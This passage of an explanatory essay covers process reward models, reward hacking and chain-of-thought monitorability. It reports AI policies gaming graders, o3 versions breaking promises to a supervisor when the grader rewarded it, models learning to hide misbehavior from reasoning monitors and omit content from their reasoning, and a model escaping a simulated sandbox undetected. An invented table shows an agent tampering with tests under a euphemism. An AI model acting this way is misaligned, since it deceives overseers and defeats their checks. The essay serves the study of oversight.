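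Skywork's PRM failed differently, by rewarding elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of the increase in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 competition without changing the mathematics. The average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were reworded, so wording accounted for 43 percent of the gain. The rest isn't evidence of better reasoning either, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

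Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average. The smaller PRM may be more sensitive to style, but training also rewarded the policy for using whatever wording scored best. Tests on ordinary solutions can easily miss this weakness to wording.

Resistance to one kind of attack also did not reliably predict resistance to others. The researchers searched directly for added text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On solutions not used in the search, the smaller Skywork PRM's average score rose from 0.31 to 0.92, while the larger one's rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. Qwen's PRM, whose average did not rise at all, was the one that failed within 100 steps of training.

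The AIME problems were far too hard for such a small policy, so even a perfect PRM would have had few good solutions to reward. Cheng and colleagues used easier problems, a larger policy and a PRM trained on human labels. Their results show that training against a PRM can improve a policy before the policy learns to exploit it. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5 to 49.3 percent, slightly above the 48.3 percent from training on answer checks. But these figures are for the best version saved during training. Reward hacking set in around step 270 of that run, and it eventually appeared in every run that relied on the PRM alone.

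### DeepSeek's decision against reward models

DeepSeek had already rejected PRMs for its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labeling does not scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

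DeepSeek instead rewarded reasoning with fixed rules, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running tests on code. With these rewards, the score of an experimental version called R1-Zero rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024. The company also ruled out learned ORMs for reasoning tasks, so much of its objection applied to learned scores in general. It did use reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. It still thought PRMs were good for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and it said its failures did not prove the approach unworkable.

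Relying on rules weakened the readability claim, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. This is a small alignment tax of the kind OpenAI had hoped process supervision would avoid.

Later in 2025, DeepSeek returned to learned scores for reasoning with DeepSeekMath-V2's proof grader, which scores whole proofs and so avoids having to define a step. DeepSeek also used a reward model to train DeepSeek-V4 on tasks that are hard to verify. A leading developer has thus accepted the risks of a learned grader where rules cannot supply a reward, but these disclosures do not describe a return to scoring individual steps.

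### What o3's training suggests about judges

A policy can learn habits that score well without representing the grader. A more capable policy might also work out what its grader rewards and act on that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, measured it in four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run.

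Two copies of each version of o3 were trained on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents stated, for example, that the grader rewarded single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. A model that follows the grader will use different quotation marks in the two cases. Across three such choices of coding style, later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership than earlier ones did. Behavior changed much less between versions when users and leadership conflicted.

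The researchers also tested honesty, using a task that a model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that leadership wanted honesty, the latest version broke its promise 87 percent of the time. When they said that the grader rewarded honesty and that leadership wanted the task finished, it did so 9 percent of the time. The earliest version broke its promise 40 percent of the time in the first case and 24 percent in the second.

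These versions had received no safety training. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and less certain. But tests of other models also found an increase. Redwood Research trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. That version shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

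Højmark and colleagues did not test step rewards. They suspect that training on outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, because learning what the grader favors helps a policy score well under almost any reward. By the same reasoning, replacing answer checks with a judge would not remove the tendency, but a reward-seeking policy would then only have to write something the judge accepts, whereas a reliable answer check requires the right answer. In a post about the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers warn that with an imperfect grader, a policy can pursue "what looks correct over what is correct".

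Judge labels have this problem even if developers train each step separately, as DeepMind did in the loan task, because the model can still earn reward with steps that look better than they are.

### Exploiting the completer and exploiting the judge

A PRM can mispredict the label a step would get. Skywork's PRM apparently did this when it predicted success for solutions with wrong answers. Rollouts would have exposed the mistake, because a finished solution's rollout label is the result of the answer check. A PRM trained on judge labels can make similar mistakes. But a policy can also exploit flaws in the labels themselves, and even a PRM that predicted those labels perfectly would not prevent this.

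Rollout labels push the policy toward any step that predicts success for the completer, such as an unexplained guess at the answer that the completer tends to adopt. The policy could also learn shorthand that the completer can use but a person can't follow.

Training on judge labels pushes the policy toward steps the judge rates as sound, whether or not they are. When asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5, the policy might write that there are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, that "these groups are clearly distinct", and that the total is therefore 70. An unreliable judge could accept these steps, but a check of the final answer would reject the solution.

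A better judge would detect that the groups overlap, but a policy that improves along with the judge may also write errors that are harder to detect. Rollout labels would give mistaken steps higher scores if the completer improved.

The harm from exploiting an automatic step score depends on the task. In mathematics with known answers, exploiting the completer at least tends to produce right answers. Where the policy can influence the outcome measure, exploiting the completer can lead to tampering with that measure. Exploiting the judge produces persuasive mistakes, which are most dangerous in tasks where nobody can check the result, the same tasks process supervision was meant to cover.

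Combining the labels, as Qwen did, prevents only some of this. A judge that checks whether each step is valid has no reason to reject a sentence that merely promises a solution. The sentence's hard rollout label will also be positive if any continuation solves the problem.

### Whether people would do better

A person who read only a promise to solve a problem would notice that the solution was missing. OpenAI's labelers might have marked that promise as neutral, but at the last line they had to consider whether the solution was complete.

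The available experiments test fixed PRMs trained on human labels, not people in this role. In experiments by Gadetsky and colleagues, one such PRM gave high scores to blank responses. The researchers have not fully explained why it failed sooner than their PRM trained without human labels, but a person reading the new solutions could have rejected the blank ones.

Having people read every solution would be slow. Cheng and colleagues' policies generated 512 solutions per training step, or 256,000 in a run of 500 steps, which is more than three times as many as OpenAI's labelers read for all of PRM800K.

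Training can also exploit people's weaknesses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how models trained on human preferences learn to use features that tend to win approval, such as an authoritative tone or particular formatting. People scoring steps under the same training pressure would probably avoid the crudest failures, but they could still approve a convincing mistake. Unlike a fixed PRM, however, they can notice a new trick and change their standards.

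### Retraining the scorer and adding answer checks

Developers could give an automatic scorer some of that flexibility by retraining it on the policy's latest solutions, as Cheng and colleagues recommend. New rollouts would correct a PRM that had predicted success for wrong solutions. But a guess that helps the completer would get a high label again, because it would help in the new rollouts too. Asking the same judge for new labels would correct the PRM's errors in copying the judge, but not the judge's own errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that when a policy and its scorer adapt to each other, they often entrench the blind spots they share. Correcting these errors requires someone who recognizes the trick, or a check that does not share the scorer's weakness.

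Known answers can provide such a check. Cheng and colleagues trained a policy using PRM scores on all 8,000 problems and answer checks on about 800 of them. Average accuracy reached 53.3 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for the PRM alone, and training remained stable.

Gadetsky and colleagues did not see that stability, though they used the same training code and the same share of answer checks. With their PRM trained on human labels, reward hacking still cut short at least one run for each of the three policies. Cheng and colleagues also saw a collapse when they doubled the weight of the PRM's scores. The policy began writing long, repetitive solutions that passed the answer check because they ended in right answers, and accuracy fell sharply within five training steps.

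Adding answer checks also weakens the safety argument. The checks require some problems with known answers, which limits the reach claim, and they reward early steps for a later result, contrary to the incentives claim. Because Cheng and colleagues chose the checked problems at random, a policy that couldn't tell which problems were checked would have an incentive to answer every problem correctly. That is useful in mathematics, but a policy that could influence the outcome measure would have the same incentive to tamper with it on every problem.

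## OpenAI's finding against rewarding the visible reasoning

In 2023, OpenAI described training a model to produce human-endorsed reasoning as a safety benefit. Two years later, its researchers warned that strong pressure on the content of the reasoning can teach a model to hide misbehavior. Bowen Baker worked on both projects.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second model to monitor the chain of thought of a model in training, and reduced the reward when the monitor found bad intentions. At first the penalty reduced misbehavior. As training with the penalty continued, the model still misbehaved but stopped revealing this in its reasoning, so the monitor no longer detected it. Developers who apply such a penalty can therefore lose their best means of noticing misbehavior that continues.

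### Approved reasoning and actual reasoning

This result bears mainly on the readability claim, that people can follow the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues hoped that understandable reasoning would eventually help people detect deceptive or unethical actions, but this only works if the text shows what actually led to the action. They had conceded that it does not necessarily do so, and thought this caveat especially important where a model might deceive.

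*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* separates three properties of a chain of thought. It is correct if its steps are right, plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if its steps correspond to the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of nationality but writes, truthfully, that the applicant's expenses exceed their income. The explanation is correct and plausible but unfaithful, because the applicant's finances didn't determine the decision. A reward model that scores only the text cannot distinguish such a rationalization from faithful reasoning.

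OpenAI's human labelers could check whether a step was right and easy to verify, but, like automatic labelers, they couldn't check whether GPT-4 had relied on it. The objection to training on approved text therefore applies to human labels too. Automatic labels make this training pressure easier to sustain, because a developer can label the policy's newest reasoning repeatedly during training.

### The 2025 joint statement

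Four months after Baker and colleagues' paper, 41 researchers from competing AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits published a joint statement, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning. The statement gives two reasons why the written reasoning may be informative. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, who co-authored OpenAI's 2023 study, endorsed it.

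Nearly all leading models have to write out some of their reasoning because they use the Transformer architecture, in which information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token. Results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the text, so a long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which works like scratch paper. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they could manage without it, and some openly state plans to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

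Neither reason guarantees that a monitor will catch misbehavior. A model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues expected outcome feedback to produce strategies that are hard to understand. Korbak and colleagues partly reverse this argument. They point out that pure outcome training rewards only the result, so it doesn't directly push a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. Process supervision does score the reasoning, which might make it a less faithful record of how the model decides. Their examples of process supervision include training for shorter reasoning, valid steps, a certain style or the absence of offensive content. These probably carry different risks, because a model can produce valid arithmetic by calculating correctly but can make a harmful plan look harmless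 just by rewording it.

Korbak and colleagues warn that outcome training can make reasoning drift away from legible English, as happened with DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Training the final answer to look good may also indirectly change the reasoning, because the same network writes both. If developers repeatedly use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, they may select for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag.

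The signatories thought process supervision might make models reason more safely and allow supervision of tasks that are hard to evaluate. If it greatly improved a model's alignment and reduced its monitorability only slightly, they wrote, developers might decide that the reduction was justified. They called for research on this trade-off but offered no measurements of it.

### How judge and rollout labels differ

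A judge label depends on how a step reads, while a rollout label depends on what follows from it. Rollout labels should therefore put less direct pressure on a model to make its reasoning look good. An invented example shows the difference. A coding agent has a program that fails a test, and it can edit the test file. The table gives three possible first steps, with a judge's score for each and the chance that the agent will end up passing the tests, which is what a soft rollout label estimates:

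| First step | Judge's score | Chance of passing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll trace the failing case to find the bug." | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| "I can't find the bug, so I'll make the test accept the wrong result." | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| "I'll update the test to match the program's current behavior." | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.65 |

The second and third steps describe the same tampering, one with a plain admission and one with a euphemism. Rollout labels score both above honest work, but they don't favor the euphemism over the admission. An agent trained on them would learn to tamper, but a monitor reading its reasoning might still find a plain admission. The judge scores honest work highest, but it also scores the euphemism much higher than the admission.

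The advantage of rollout labels depends on the completer. Some models refuse to help with open cheating. As the completer, such a model might repair the program after reading the admission but continue tampering after reading the euphemism. The admission would then get a lower rollout label, and training would again favor the euphemism. The judge's instructions also matter, because a judge told to check only whether calculations are valid would probably not penalize a stated intention.

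No published experiment appears to have compared how judge and rollout labels affect monitorability, so this difference is an inference from what the labels measure. The closest experiments test whether reasoning about a document stays true to it. *GRACE* (2026) trained small Qwen models to answer questions from a supplied text. Rewarding only the answers improved the smallest model's answers, but its average score for steps supported by the text fell from 67.7 to 63.6 according to one judge model and from 68.2 to 64.8 according to another. For the two larger models, adding a PRM that scored each step's support improved both the answers and the reasoning, compared with rewarding answers alone.

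In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) combined a step checker with new continuations of the reasoning. The checker scored each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the source text supported it and −1 if not, and these scores counted only when the final answer was right. The method also cut the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence, had the model continue from the supported part, and compared the rewards of the two versions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answer accuracy averaged 62.3 on a 100-point scale, compared with 38.7 after standard outcome-based training. The share of answers supported by the text rose only from 77.3 to 79.8 percent.

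Before this training, the text supported 67 percent of the model's answers to questions about news articles, but only 6 percent of its chains of thought were free of unsupported sentences. When GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on the unsupported sentences, at least one usually led the model to an unsupported answer.

Both papers call reasoning "faithful" when the source text supports it. Reasoning can meet that standard without being a faithful record of the model's computation, because a model could learn to cite the right passage for an answer it reached some other way. These results support using step rewards to get sounder reasoning, but they don't settle whether such rewards make misbehavior harder to detect.

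### The reply from purely process-based training

A defender of process supervision can reply that Baker and colleagues' result comes from mixing two kinds of reward. The outcome reward gave the agent an incentive to misbehave, and the penalty on its reasoning gave it an incentive to hide the misbehavior. In the table, the euphemism scores highest only when the two scores are added. With the judge's score alone, honest work scores highest, and the agent gains nothing from tampering, whether or not it admits it.

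This reply holds only if training treats each step separately, as MONA does, and the judge prefers honest work to every disguise the policy can find. If the policy found a euphemism that the judge scored at 0.95, it would learn to use that euphemism even without an outcome reward.

Critics answer that purely process-based training may not be competitive, because it seems to teach a model to imitate its overseer. This is partly too pessimistic, since people can often recognize good work they couldn't have produced, as when an editor picks the better of two plots without being able to write either. DeepSeek's proof writer also did well on competition problems after learning from a grader's judgments instead of answer checks. But competition proofs contain everything a grader needs, unlike the steps of a long project such as Byrnes's airplane design. On such a project, a developer could get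 better results by rewarding outcomes, and competitive pressure would push others to do the same.

One proposed compromise lets the model think privately before presenting each step to a judge, and only the judge's score affects training. A separate monitor reads the private reasoning and might catch a plan to fool the judge, since the model has no direct incentive to disguise its thoughts there. However, Korbak and colleagues warned that training the presented steps could still change the private reasoning, because the same network writes both.

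### Monitorability in 2026

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models could hide their reasoning was fairly reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models could do little to control what they wrote while reasoning. A model that can't control its reasoning when asked is less likely to hide information from a monitor.

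OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company did not intend this. OpenAI disputed a press report that a new technique for improving performance might have made the model's thinking less transparent. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the joint statement, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder.

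In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes using two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Base models that predicted text better also reasoned better without writing, and some changes to the architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Monitorability is a core pillar of OpenAI's own safety arguments.

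The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found on December 2 that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the institute's figures. GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes among tested models. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

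Another test shows how often models can evade overseers who can't rely on the reasoning. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alert, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, so about 16 percent of the runs ended in an undetected escape. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

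None of these findings shows that step labels caused the decline. But every kind of step label covers only the written steps, which is a limitation when a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything. If the model no longer needs the written steps, training can improve them without changing how it reaches its answer. The need to write out reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues described, protects monitoring only on tasks too hard for a model to do internally, and the range of such tasks is shrinking.

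### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Training the chain of thought doesn't always make it less useful to a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The reward is based on mutual information, which is high when the output is much easier to predict with the reasoning than without it. This measure needs neither step labels nor a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular reader.

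The researchers tested this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, one through training to make it shorter, one through training against a monitor, and one through training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses from the reasoning, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

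This reward differs from both automatic step labels. A rollout label measures whether a step leads to the right result, whereas mutual information measures how much the reasoning reveals about what the model will do, right or wrong. In the coding example, a plain admission of tampering should score well because it makes the edited test easy to predict. But the reward doesn't guarantee readability, because reasoning could also be informative in a code that people can't read.

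### Developers' policies

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published a common position, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that, all else being equal, developers avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and train them only to produce better outputs and actions. It makes a possible exception for process supervision, which future research might justify even if the method makes models harder to monitor.

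Because rollout labels reward steps for leading to better results, they fit this norm more easily than judge labels do. Judge labels are closer to the exception, and a judge of mathematical validity fits it better than a judge of whether reasoning sounds safe. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language is harder to classify, since its purpose was readability.

The Forum also declined to recommend showing chains of thought to the public, because doing so might pressure developers to clean them up. It did want developers to publish monitorability tests, which they have done only in part. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, covering how natural and faithful the reasoning is, how well monitors detect misbehavior, and how much reading the reasoning helps them. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found each indicator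 in at least one company's disclosures, but no company had reported all four. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the European Union's code of practice turns the joint statement's request for such reports into a filing to the AI Office.

Rules could instead prohibit training against the chain of thought. A contributor to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that tests alone would be too weak. ("Neuralese" is reasoning in a model's internal numbers instead of words.) If a finished model failed a test, repeating its training would be very expensive, so the developer would probably make a small correction to pass. Monitorability tests also cover only kinds of misbehavior someone has already thought of, while readable reasoning can reveal others.
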